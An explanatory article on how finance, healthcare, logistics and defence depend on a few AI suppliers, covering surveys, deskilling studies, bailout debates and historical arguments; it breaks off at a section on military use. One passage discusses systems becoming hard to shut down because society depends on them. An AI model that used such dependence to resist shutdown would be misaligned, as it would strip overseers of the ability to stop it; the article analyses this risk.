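# Dependence of finance, healthcare, defence and logistics on AI systems, and the pressure to protect what cannot be replaced

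## What is the argument that dependence on AI leads to its protection?

Banks, hospitals, armed forces and freight companies now do part of their work with artificial intelligence, and many of them depend on the same few AI suppliers, which provide AI models or the computing to run them. If one supplier failed, many services could fail with it. Some people argue that once a society cannot do without a supplier, protecting the supplier comes to look the same as protecting the society, even when the supplier has poor management or unsafe systems. The argument borrows from debates about banks that are "too big to fail". A much older version of it is the fear that people will come to need their machines too much to switch them off.

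Suppose a bank uses an AI application to check card payments for fraud, a hospital uses one to summarise patients' records for the doctors on shift, a military planner uses one to sort supply requests, and a freight company uses one to plan its lorry routes. Each application comes from a different vendor, and the customers have no dealings with one another. But all four applications rely on the same AI model, which runs in one cloud company's data centres. If the model goes down, all four customers lose their tools at the same time. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several systems fail at once because of something they share. The hospital may even have bought a second application as a fallback without knowing that it relies on the same model.

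### The AI supply chain

A hospital that uses AI sees only the top of a stack of suppliers. Specialised chips at the bottom do the calculations. Data centres house the chips and need a large, steady supply of electricity. Cloud computing companies rent out the computing capacity, so most organisations that use AI never own the machines. Developers use this capacity to train and run models. A February 2026 bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, describes the upper part of the stack as computing power, cloud infrastructure and data that feed into "foundation models", large models that developers can adapt to many tasks, with user-facing applications on top.

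A fault in a system that many applications are built on can stop all of them, including competing products, while a fault in a single application hurts that application's customers.

Where the chain ends is partly a matter of choice. *The Invisible Backbone*, a 2026 paper from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, treats energy as a separate sector but counts transmission lines and on-site generation built for an AI data centre as part of the AI sector. Anyone who proposes to protect "AI" therefore has to decide how much of the chain the word covers.

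### Use, dependence and indispensability

Suppose the hospital starts with a tool that summarises each patient's record before the doctor arrives. At first it uses the tool without depending on it. If the tool fails, doctors read the record themselves and the ward runs a little late.

Two years later, the hospital plans its staffing on the assumption that the tool works. It employs fewer clerks, and each doctor sees more patients per shift. Without the tool's summaries, the emergency department can no longer treat people at an acceptable pace. The hospital is now dependent on the tool, meaning that it cannot perform an essential function at an acceptable level without it.

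How fast the hospital could replace the tool determines whether it is also indispensable. A hospital with a second supplier's model already tested and connected still depends on having such a tool, but can lose this one. If a replacement would take six weeks to test and patients would come to serious harm within a day, the tool is indispensable. The same system can be indispensable overnight but replaceable over a year, so arguments about whether a country "could switch" often make no progress until someone specifies a time frame.

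Many of the figures in this debate measure use rather than dependence. Americans for Responsible Innovation cite a 2024 survey in which 64 percent of US federal employees used AI applications several times a week or daily, and a rise of almost 150 percent in AI-related federal contracts, to $675 million, in the year to August 2023. Both numbers are old for this field, and neither is much help in judging what would stop if the tools disappeared. The same paper notes that financial institutions have relied on AI to detect fraud for over a decade. That sounds closer to dependence, but on something other than today's foundation models, since systems that old cannot have started out as calls to them.

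US law defines critical infrastructure by the damage its loss would do. The definition, which Congress enacted in 2001 in a section of the U.S. Code headed *Critical infrastructures protection* (title 42, section 5195c), covers "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual, so vital to the United States" that their incapacity or destruction "would have a debilitating impact" on the country's security, its economy, the health or safety of its people, or several of these at once. It does not depend on how many people use a system or how well its owner manages it.

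In the same section, Congress made it national policy that any disruption to the operation of such infrastructure be "rare, brief, geographically limited in effect, manageable" and minimally harmful. The policy concerns the infrastructure's operation, and Congress promised nothing to any particular company. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*, a 2026 briefing for legislators, likewise describes the definition as focused on identifying and protecting systems and assets.

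### The argument in five steps

1. Essential functions move to AI. Organisations hand over tasks because the tool is cheaper, faster or better, and each decision can be sensible taken alone. Governments do the same, sometimes in a hurry. Americans for Responsible Innovation quote a January 2026 memorandum in which Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, told the department that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being the match between what an AI system does and what people want from it.

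2. Supply concentrates. Developing a leading model has very high fixed costs, so few companies do it, and thousands of applications end up calling a handful of models.

3. Substitutes and human skills decline. The hospital lets its old software contract lapse. The clerks who knew the manual procedure leave, and nobody trains new ones. Rival suppliers lose the customers who would have kept them in business.

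4. Those who would be harmed want the service kept running. Patients, account holders and shippers want this, and so do the organisations that serve them. Governments want it twice over, because they use the service themselves and because voters will blame them if it stops.

5. Protection spreads from the service to the company and the system behind it. The model, the engineers who understand it and the contracts for computing all sit inside one company, so in an emergency the quickest way to save the service is to save the company. And since a different model would behave differently in every application that calls it, the quickest way to save the applications is to keep the same model running.

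Researchers can in principle measure the first three steps, which need not happen together. A bank could move all its fraud checks to AI and still keep two suppliers and a trained manual team. Some evidence on human skill comes from a review of 74 studies in healthcare, aviation and the military, cited by Americans for Responsible Innovation. It found that people oversee decisions less well once an automated system offers them an answer. That finding is about attention, so it makes lost skill more plausible but does not demonstrate it.

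The fourth step is hard to dispute, and most of the doubt concerns the fifth. A government can want hospitals to keep working without wanting the present owners to keep their shares or the present model to stay in service. It could replace the managers, as governments have sometimes done when they rescued banks. It could also move the model to another operator, or pay for a few months of continued service while customers switch. But these options take preparation, and a government with no plan when an outage begins probably could not keep the service running without also protecting the company. The fifth step is strongest in that situation.

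The shift from protecting a service to protecting the company that provides it can also begin quietly, in the wording of a proposal. Congress wrote of "systems and assets", but Americans for Responsible Innovation define the AI sector as "organizations, facilities, technologies, and industries" whose main purpose is AI, and want the government to identify "Systemically Important Entities" among them. There is a good reason to do so, since somebody has to receive the warnings and meet the security standards, but the list of things to protect would then include companies by name.

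### Protection against what?

"Protection" covers at least four different things in this debate, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Protection against attack means guarding data centres, models and power supplies from sabotage, theft and tampering. Americans for Responsible Innovation ask for this in a paper that raises concerns about attackers who corrupt a model's training data or steal its weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. This is the least controversial kind of protection, and it tends to bring obligations. The same paper would require AI companies to report incidents and meet security baselines.

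Protection against bankruptcy means public money, loans or guarantees for a supplier that cannot pay its debts. A company can have physical protection without it. For example, soldiers can guard a data centre while its owner goes through bankruptcy court.

Dependence on an AI system may discourage regulators from restricting it. A regulator who finds a serious fault in a model might normally restrict it until the developer fixes the problem. If the restriction would also halt fraud checks at forty banks, the regulator has a reason to wait, accept the developer's promise to fix the fault, or settle for a fine. This protection does not require a legislature to vote for an exemption, and it is difficult to document because an investigation that nobody opened leaves few records.

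The most extreme form of protection is protection against shutdown, where people keep running a system they have reason to think is dangerous, because stopping it would do immediate and certain harm. Writers on AI safety count dependence among several properties that make a system hard to shut down. Protection against shutdown needs to be considered separately from financial rescue, because a rescue can keep a safe product running, and a government can force a dangerous model offline even if its owner is rich.

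### Will it happen, and should it?

The five steps are a prediction that pressure to protect AI suppliers will arise. Whether governments should give in to that pressure is a separate question, and many people who accept the prediction oppose protection.

In November 2025 Sarah Friar, chief financial officer of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, suggested a federal "backstop" for investment in AI infrastructure, meaning a government promise to absorb some of the losses. Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* says that Friar walked the comments back after public outrage; Axios (2025) called the suggestion misunderstood. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company would not take a government bailout if it failed, as Truthout reported. Some weeks later David Sacks, the White House's lead adviser on AI, wrote that AI-related investment accounted for half of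 GDP growth and that "We can't afford to go backwards." In the passage the institute quotes, Sacks did not ask for a rescue, but someone else could use his claim to argue for one.

Leicht, in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, observed that the failure of the leading developers "was beginning to feel unthinkable". The Open Markets Institute also expects a bailout campaign and wrote its report to oppose one. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* urges the federal government to rule out a rescue in advance, and lists support the industry already receives, including direct federal investment in AI companies and a $1 billion loan to restart a nuclear plant that will power Microsoft's data centres. Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025) recalls that the US government carried much of the risk of building the railroads in the 19th century while the companies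 kept the rewards, and that Congress eventually had to deal with the results. On this middle view, public support might be defensible if it came with firm conditions from the start, such as equal access for all customers.

The OpenAI episode is weaker evidence for the five-step argument than it first appears. Sacks's reason was economic growth. Axios pointed to Nvidia chips that serve as collateral for billions of dollars of loans, so a fall in demand for chips would hurt the lenders. Both concerns could arise even if no hospital depended on ChatGPT. A company can become too big to fail because of what investors would lose, long before its product is essential to anyone. The five-step argument is about users' dependence, so it needs evidence about users.

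### Earlier versions

Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, made an early version of the argument in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter published under the name Cellarius in The Press of Christchurch on 13 June 1863. Butler described machines as a new kingdom of life, predicted that they would come to rule, and proposed that people destroy all of them at once. If anyone objected that this was impossible, he argued, the objection proved "that our servitude has commenced in good earnest". Butler was partly joking, and he inferred servitude too quickly. People could not abolish farming overnight either, but that hardly makes them servants of their crops. Still, he saw that people's inability to remove something reveals something about who holds power.

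Butler enlarged the letter in 1865, according to a preface to *Erewhon*, and developed its theme in three chapters of that novel, published in 1872. In them, a traveller reads the treatise that persuaded a country to wreck its machines. The treatise's fictional author no longer asks for total destruction. He concedes that people without any machines would die out within weeks, and wants to get rid of only those that people can spare. He calls air "hardly more necessary for our animal life" than machines are for civilisation, and says people must choose between "much present suffering" and being gradually replaced by machines. In the story the country chooses the suffering, and a civil war is said to have halved its population.

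In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum applied the argument about machines in general to computers inside institutions. Carr (2008), in *Eliza's World*, quotes his central claim that a computer becomes indispensable once it "can no longer be factored out without fatally impairing the whole structure". Weizenbaum admitted that this was virtually a tautology, but it has a useful implication, that installing a computer might be an "irreversible commitment". He added that post-war society had not needed computers to survive; government and business made them essential by embracing them.

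The best-known statement of the argument comes from Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, reprinted the passage, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil had quoted in a book. Kaczynski wrote that humanity might "drift into a position of" dependence on machines, but would not hand them power on purpose or lose it to a revolt. People would let machines make more decisions because the machines' decisions turned out better, until the decisions became too complex for people to make. By then people would be "so dependent on them that turning them off would amount to suicide". Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, considered Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but saw "some merit in the reasoning in this single passage".

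In a response published alongside Carr's essay, Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired magazine, replaced "computer" with "printing" in Weizenbaum's passage and found that it still read as true. Societies have become irreversibly dependent on printing and writing, and in Kelly's view are better off for it, so indispensability alone is no reason to worry.

This is a strong reply to Butler and Kaczynski, because they too wrote about whole technologies. It is weaker against the five-step argument, which concerns particular suppliers. Printing never belonged to one company, and a country could lose any one printer and go on printing. Books also stay readable after their printer closes, while an application that calls a remote model stops working when the supplier's service stops, unless someone has arranged a fallback.

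## How far do finance, healthcare and logistics rely on AI?

Finance has the best evidence on reliance, because regulators ask firms which AI systems they run and who supplies them. In healthcare, a few research teams have measured how doctors perform without an AI tool they had grown used to. There is much less public evidence on logistics. Most figures for all three sectors are counts of users, so to judge reliance it helps to imagine the tool gone for an hour, a day and a month, and to ask whether the work would continue, how well, and who would do it.

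### Older machine learning and general-purpose models

Many banks have screened card payments with machine learning for years. A bank typically trains a model on its own records of past fraud. The model takes in facts about each payment, such as the amount, the shop, the country and the time since the last purchase, and its only output is the probability that the payment is fraudulent. The bank holds a copy and can run it on its own computers, so the model would keep working even if the company that wrote the software went bankrupt.

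A bank that uses a general-purpose model, such as those behind chatbots, usually does not have its own copy. Its application calls the supplier's copy over a network, so the application fails if the supplier, the data centre or the connection fails, and it may behave differently when the supplier switches to a newer model. Open-weight models are an exception, since a bank can run them itself using the weights their developers publish.

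UK finance has moved quickly towards general-purpose models. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority, foundation models made up 17 percent of AI uses. In DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), generative AI, meaning models that produce text, code or images, made up 56 percent of the AI systems that firms reported. The two categories overlap but are not identical, though different definitions alone are unlikely to explain so large a rise.

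The 2026 figures also suggest that firms rely on outside models more than they report. Firms classed 39 percent of their AI systems as third-party implementations, but 56 percent were generative, so at least 17 percent were generative systems that firms did not class as third-party. Very few banks train their own large generative models. Some may run open-weight models, but many of these "internal" systems are probably applications that a bank's engineers wrote around another company's model, and these would stop working if that company's service stopped.

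### Finance

The latest survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), gathered answers from 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other companies, 105 of which completed the full questionnaire. Of them, 86 percent used AI, compared with 75 percent in 2024 and 58 percent in 2022. These figures are self-reported, and the two regulators behind the survey cautioned that changes in its respondents and scope limit comparisons between years. The 2024 sample was only 118 firms, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*.

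Most of the AI systems that UK financial firms reported could probably disappear without much harm. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reported that firms rated only about 7 percent of them as high-materiality, roughly the ones that matter most to the business, down from 16 percent in 2024. The lower share does not show that reliance fell, because the number of high-materiality systems rose. The total number of reported systems must therefore have more than doubled, with firms adding minor uses faster than important ones.

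Outside suppliers' share of high-materiality systems also rose, from 35 to 53 percent. Together, these figures imply that the number of high-materiality systems from outside suppliers grew by about half or more in two years, though the larger sample may account for some of that. These systems still make up less than 4 percent of all AI systems firms reported. Not all of them run on chatbot-style models, since a fraud-scoring system from a specialist vendor also counts as third-party.

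Fraud detection is the clearest example of an essential use of AI. A bank has to approve or decline a card payment almost instantly, and it handles far more payments than its staff could review. If it lost its fraud model for an hour, it could fall back on fixed rules, such as blocking large payments to new recipients. Over a day, those cruder rules would block more honest customers' payments and let more fraud through. Within a month, criminals would probably have worked out the rules. Many banks, though, use an older fraud model that they run themselves or buy from a specialist, so the failure of a chatbot developer would not affect it.

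Lenders could go longer without credit scoring models, which estimate how likely an applicant is to repay. Applicants can wait a day, and lending officers can judge larger loans by hand. Existing loans would carry on as before, but after a month a lender that approves most small loans automatically would have lost much of its new business, and some households and small firms would be struggling to borrow.

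Trading firms have used automated programs for decades. A market maker, which continually offers to buy and sell, would have to withdraw its prices almost immediately if its pricing program failed. General-purpose AI has a much smaller role. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *英国央行调查：80%金融机构已用AI智能体，仅2%赋予高自主权* (2026). In the UK survey, no more than 9 percent of firms expected AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, to be executing trades, starting payments or approving customer outcomes within a year. If these firms lost their general-purpose models for a day, analysts would have to read more themselves.

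General-purpose models are more common in coding and office work. Operations and IT made up about 31 percent of reported systems, up from around 22 percent in 2024, and no other area exceeded 11 percent. Productivity and coding agents were the most widely deployed. Losing them for an hour would do a bank very little harm, but after a month it would probably have a backlog of software changes, including security fixes, and its engineers would be maintaining AI-written code that nobody on the team knows well.

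Few banks let AI talk to customers unaided. In the survey, 16 percent of firms used agents for automated customer communications, and 34 percent used them or planned to. A bank that lost such an agent could put people back on the phones within the hour if it still employed them, but if it had closed its call centre, it would need weeks or months to hire and train replacements.

#### Who supplies finance

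Supply is most concentrated in computing. The three largest suppliers accounted for 79 percent of the cloud and computing relationships that UK firms reported. Across all industries worldwide, Amazon has about 30 percent of the cloud market, Microsoft 21 percent and Google 13 percent, according to figures collected in *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026). The paper also puts Nvidia's share of the graphics processors in data centres at about 92 percent. That is the highest of these shares, but it poses the least immediate threat to a bank, because chips already installed would keep working if Nvidia stopped shipping new ones.

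The market for models looked less concentrated than the market for cloud services, at least in 2024. In that year's survey, the top three suppliers made up 73 percent of the cloud providers that firms named, 44 percent of the model providers and 33 percent of the data providers, figures that also appear in Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*. These shares need careful reading because they count relationships with suppliers. A bank with contracts at two cloud companies has two relationships, but it may be safer than a bank with one.

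Firms often know little about the AI systems they buy. In 2026, 24 percent of respondents reported deep knowledge of the third-party AI systems they use, compared with 77 percent for systems they had developed themselves. Some 81 percent relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. A bank in that position may be unable to tell whether its main tool and its fallback use the same model. Forty percent of respondents rated critical third-party dependencies as a high or severe concern, and 63 percent expected to do so within one to three years.

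#### What international authorities know

Authorities in many other countries have less information. *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), a report by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, examined how those authorities track AI. The FSB found that they were still at an "early stage", according to Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025). It counted dependence on third parties among the risks that are hardest to monitor, partly because data are scarce and suppliers disclose little. A December 2025 report published by the European Systemic Risk Board, ESRB (2025), ranked the difficulty of monitoring first among the features of AI that could worsen risks to the financial system, ahead of concentration.

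The FSB proposed indicators that authorities could collect, and proxies for when direct data are missing. In a case study of the AI supply chain, the FSB (2025) examined criticality, concentration and substitutability, which are roughly how much harm a supplier's loss would do, how many firms share it, and how easily they could replace it. Authorities need all three because the failure of a supplier with most of the market does little harm if its customers can switch in an afternoon, while a small vendor that only six banks use could be impossible to replace for a year.

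*Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026), a special feature in the November 2026 *Financial Stability Review* of the European Central Bank (ECB), covers banks and asset managers that use AI for credit scoring, fraud detection and portfolio management. Its main warning is that institutions using the same technology can share a risk even when they use it for different tasks (EconoTimes, *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability*, 2026). In the review's foreword, ECB vice-president Boris Vujčić also wrote of "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers", and extended the concern to public authorities.

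The ECB study also covers banks' exposure through other companies. A bank with an excellent fallback may have lent to a haulier, a retailer and a software company that have none. If all three lose the same AI supplier, the bank could face late repayments even though its own systems kept running. Surveys of banks' AI systems would miss this exposure.

The study offers limited evidence of dependence. It draws together existing surveys, evidence from banks and investment funds, and early research, but cautions that the surveys are not directly comparable. It cites the EU's statistical office, which found that about a fifth of EU businesses used some form of AI in 2025, roughly 6.5 percentage points more than in 2024, but this figure doesn't show how much those businesses depend on AI. The study calls for better data on AI use.

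### Healthcare

Colonoscopy provides the most direct evidence of what happens when people work without an AI tool they are used to. A doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for growths called adenomas, which can turn into cancer. A computer-aided detection system analyses the camera's video and draws a box around anything that resembles a growth. Researchers assess doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with fewer later cancers and deaths.

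#### The Polish study

In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres had performed without AI. They compared the three months before each centre introduced an AI tool with the three months after. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the study covered 1,443 examinations by 19 experienced doctors, whose detection rate fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648).

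The 95 percent confidence interval for this 6-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, though the true fall could be small. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31 percent lower in the later period.

One possible mechanism is that doctors who expect a box to appear search the screen less actively. In an earlier experiment by Troya and colleagues, doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when they used such a system. But the study by Budzyń and colleagues was not randomised, so the patients may have differed between the two periods. For example, if doctors tended to use the AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas, there would have been fewer adenomas to find in the unassisted examinations, and the rate would have fallen without any loss of skill. Seasonal changes or other trends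 could also have contributed. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a commentary, advises caution for now while accepting that AI may change how doctors behave.

#### The Norwegian trial

A Norwegian team later ran a larger test and did not find the effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors at three clinics between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure that needs no laboratory confirmation.

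| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the tool. Neither group's detection rate after the tool was removed differed significantly from its rate at the start. Three of the experienced doctors did worse at the end than at the beginning, and three did better.

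The Polish doctors were still using AI in some examinations when researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss of skill might fade once doctors no longer use the tool.

The difference matters for planning because a supplier that fails without warning leaves doctors in the Polish situation, used to the tool and suddenly without it. The Norwegian result is more relevant to a long outage. The experienced doctors' examinations after removal came, on average, about four months later than their examinations with AI, so the trial provides little evidence about the first few days. The experienced group's result may also have a simpler explanation. The tool had not raised their detection rate, so they may never have relied on it.

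The Norwegian trial was not randomised, and every doctor went through the phases in the same order, so improvement with practice could have hidden a loss of skill. This is a particular problem for the less experienced doctors, whose first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

Other studies do not settle the question either. Okumura and colleagues, whom the Norwegian team discuss, found that unassisted detection held up over the three years after AI arrived, but doctors may again have improved with practice over such a long period. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) studied six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI later did better. Loss of skill is therefore plausible but unconfirmed, and it may depend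 on whether doctors use the tool to learn or to save effort.

Even taken at face value, the Polish figures show a service that gets worse without AI but does not stop. Doctors would find an adenoma in about six fewer patients per hundred examinations, which is serious for those patients, but a clinic could stay open. Researchers also have not established how much the tool improves patients' health. The review *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that trials consistently show AI raises detection, especially of very small polyps, but that long-term studies of deaths from bowel cancer are still lacking.

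Clinics can also replace this particular tool. The Norwegian clinics used GI Genius, which Cosmo Intelligent Medical Devices developed and Medtronic distributes. Pedersen and colleagues cite a comparison that found only minor differences between rival companies' systems.

#### Other uses in hospitals

For most other uses, the effects of losing a tool have to be inferred from the job it does. *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence on clinicians' skill after exposure to AI.

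Some radiology software reads scans as they arrive and moves suspected strokes to the top of the queue. If the software fails, radiologists can still read the scans, and referring doctors can telephone about urgent cases. But an hour's outage could harm a patient whose doctor did not suspect a stroke. If the outage lasted a month, the department might bring in extra staff to read scans. These products usually come from specialist companies and use older, narrow machine learning. Regulators generally authorise them for a stated medical purpose, so a hospital cannot simply replace one with a general-purpose model.

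Note-taking tools depend much more on general-purpose models. They record a consultation, transcribe it and draft the clinical note. If the tool fails for an hour, doctors can type their own notes. After a day without it, the clinic would be running late. After a month, a hospital that had added appointments because it counted on the tool to draft notes would have to cancel some of them. Hospitals can choose between many such products, but a second one works as a fallback only if it runs on a different model, so they need to ask each vendor which model it uses.

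Every emergency department has to triage patients, or sort them by urgency, but nurses can do this from a written protocol. They would notice the loss of an AI tool mainly when the waiting room was full. The risk is greater if a health service uses AI to decide which callers need an ambulance. People could die during a day of slow or crude decisions, so the service would need enough trained call-handlers to take over.

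A failure in claims processing takes much longer to cause harm. Hospitals and insurers can use AI to assign billing codes, check claims and decide which ones to pay. No patient suffers if this stops for an hour, and probably none does if it stops for a day. But hospitals use the money from claims to pay their staff and suppliers, and after a month without it, a small hospital with little cash could be close to closing. An inventory of "critical clinical systems" might still leave out claims processing.

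### Logistics

No single regulator oversees hauliers, warehouses, ports and airlines in the way that the Bank of England and the FCA oversee financial firms. Operators have commercial reasons to publicise savings in fuel, time or labour, but few reasons to publish what would happen if their systems failed. A freight company's announcement that AI plans its routes is evidence that it uses the tool. It would take a real outage, or a drill in which the company moved a normal day's freight without the tool, to show whether the company depends on it.

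Cross-industry data are only weak evidence of how much logistics relies on AI. EconoTimes reports that an ECB publication cited US survey data showing greater AI use in information technology, finance and professional services than in manufacturing. Businesses that handle physical goods may therefore be behind, but a factory is a poor proxy for a parcel network. Estimates for logistics therefore have to start from how the work is organised, and they are much less certain than the figures for finance.

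Mathematicians have worked on delivery routing since the 1950s, and much routing software still searches for short routes with methods unrelated to language models. Machine learning helps by predicting traffic and how long each stop will take. If the software failed for an hour, most drivers would carry on with the route they already had. If it were still down the next day, dispatchers could reuse old routes, which would work well for a haulier that serves the same shops every week but badly for a parcel company with new addresses every morning. Over a month, the parcel company would need more drivers and vehicles to deliver the same number of parcels, or have to turn customers away.

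A failure in demand forecasting takes longer to cause harm. A retailer predicts how much of each product its shops will sell and orders stock to match. If today's forecast is missing, yesterday's is nearly as good. After a month without forecasts, the retailer would be short of some goods and overstocked with others, unless its planners went back to simple averages of past sales. Sellers of fresh food would have these problems within days. Large companies can build forecasting models from their own sales records and keep a copy, while smaller ones tend to rent the service along with their other business software.

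Automated warehouses are probably where logistics could stop fastest. Control software directs the robots and conveyors, and in the densest warehouses people cannot easily walk in and fetch the goods. If the software fails, work halts within minutes. However, this is dependence on automation in general, because the control software is largely conventional code. Machine learning is used for narrower jobs, such as recognising an object for a robot arm to pick up. If a general-purpose model that managers use to answer questions about stock failed, the conveyors could keep running.

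A container terminal relies on a database that records where each container is and which ship or lorry it is waiting for. Without that record, staff at a large terminal cannot find the right container among thousands, and a day's failure would leave lorries queueing at the gates. Ports may add AI to predict when ships will arrive or to decide how to stack containers. If only the AI failed, the port would keep working, but cranes would make more unnecessary moves and ships would wait longer. When a "smart port" stops working, an outside observer could easily blame the AI for a database failure.

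In air traffic control, human controllers keep aircraft apart using radar, radio and conventional software. AI is better suited to advisory jobs, such as predicting congestion or how long an aircraft will spend on the runway. Controllers who lost those predictions would leave wider gaps between aircraft and accept fewer flights, so passengers would face delays within a day. Safety would depend on AI only if authorities relied on its predictions to schedule more traffic than controllers could handle without it, and could not reduce that traffic quickly.

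A large operator that trains its own routing and forecasting models may be little affected if an AI developer fails, though it still depends on the data centres that run those models. Logistics companies are more likely to use general-purpose models for paperwork, such as customs forms, emails from shippers and customer enquiries. Goods cannot cross a border without the right documents, so if a freight forwarder had replaced its customs clerks with an AI tool, a day's outage could leave containers waiting at the port even if every crane and lorry was working.

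### Is adoption wide but shallow?

Sceptics can point to good evidence that many organisations use AI but few would lose much without it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Of their firms, 69 percent actively used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

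Estimates of adoption also depend on which firms are surveyed. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites an official survey from early 2025 in which 21 percent of finance and real-estate firms had adopted AI, compared with about 75 percent in the regulators' 2024 survey. Across the whole economy, the adoption rate was more than twice as high among larger firms as among smaller ones. The lower figure is a better guide to what the typical firm does. Estimates of the harm from an outage, however, should weight firms by the number of customers they serve, because losing one large bank's fraud checks would affect far more people than losing a hundred small brokers' chatbots.

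People close to the financial sector describe its use of AI quite differently. In slides on the FSB's work, Oezcan (2025), a member of its secretariat, called the increased adoption of AI "not yet transformational". The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance wrote in *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) that AI was rapidly becoming "a central, structural component of the global financial ecosystem".

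Data on systems in production partly support both views. In the UK survey, 80 percent of the firms that answered the full questionnaire had deployed AI agents, and the same share used them to support human decisions. Forty-six percent of firms used agents that could carry out actions within predefined rules, and 22 percent used agents that needed human approval for certain actions. Only 2 percent had agents that could start and complete actions with little human involvement at the time.

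Use is also very uneven. Almost half the firms reported ten or fewer AI systems, while the ten heaviest users accounted for 43 percent of all systems. An average across firms therefore obscures the few most likely to depend on AI. The survey figures do not identify those ten firms. A firm with hundreds of minor tools could also be less dependent than one that runs all its payments through a single model.

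The executives' 1.5 hours a week may understate how much their firms rely on AI. A fraud model checks payments all night without any executive opening it, and a bank's chief executive may never have seen the system whose loss would hurt the bank most. The employment finding is better evidence of how well firms could manage without AI. If AI has not changed the number of staff at nine firms in ten, most of those firms probably still have people who could do the work without it. Staff can lose a skill while they keep their jobs, as the Polish doctors may have done, but it is much easier to retrain people who still work there.

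AI may be shifting from helping people with tasks to carrying them out. An ECB publication cites data from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on use of its Claude.ai service. Interactions in which the AI carried out a task rather than helping a person do it rose from 27 to 39 percent of task-related use between January and August 2025. Those figures are more than a year old and cover one company's users, who are hardly typical of banks or hospitals. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey also expected AI to have more effect in the following three years than in the previous three, though they predicted an average cut in employment of only 0.7 percent.

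The sceptics are therefore largely right about general-purpose models today. Few essential services in these sectors seem likely to stop within an hour if one developer's model went offline. The sceptics' case is weaker for cloud computing, because older in-house models may also run on it, and for month-long outages, because postponed work becomes essential by then. The table compares the sectors on roughly the properties that the FSB examined. Its entries are estimates based on how the work is done, except for the figures for UK finance and colonoscopy.

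| | Finance | Healthcare | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential work that uses AI | Fraud checks and automated lending; mostly older machine learning | Image reading, triage and claims; note-taking where clinics have added appointments | Warehouse control, routing and stock forecasts; customs paperwork where clerks have gone |
| Supplier concentration | High in computing: three suppliers have 79% of UK firms' cloud and computing relationships (DIGIT) | Rival makers for colonoscopy tools; note-taking products may share the same few models | No comparable figures; large operators can run their own models, smaller ones tend to rent |
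| Fallback | Fixed rules for fraud and staff for larger loans; weak where firms do not know which model a vendor uses | Clinicians, possibly with lower detection at first; written protocols for triage | Old routes and simple averages; little manual fallback in dense automated warehouses |
| After an hour | Cruder fraud checks | Doctors type their own notes; some urgent scans wait | Automated warehouses halt if control software fails; most deliveries continue |
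| After a day | More fraud and more blocked customers | Clinics run late | Parcel delays; goods wait for documents |
| After a month | New lending shrinks; software fixes pile up | Cancelled appointments; unpaid claims threaten small hospitals | Higher costs and misplaced stock |

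## What does the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic show about military dependence?

Surveys can only estimate what an organisation would lose without its AI model, but in 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had to find out. After a dispute with Anthropic over how the military could use the company's Claude models, the department spent about seven months removing them, and used them in a war with Iran during that time.

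### What the US military uses AI for

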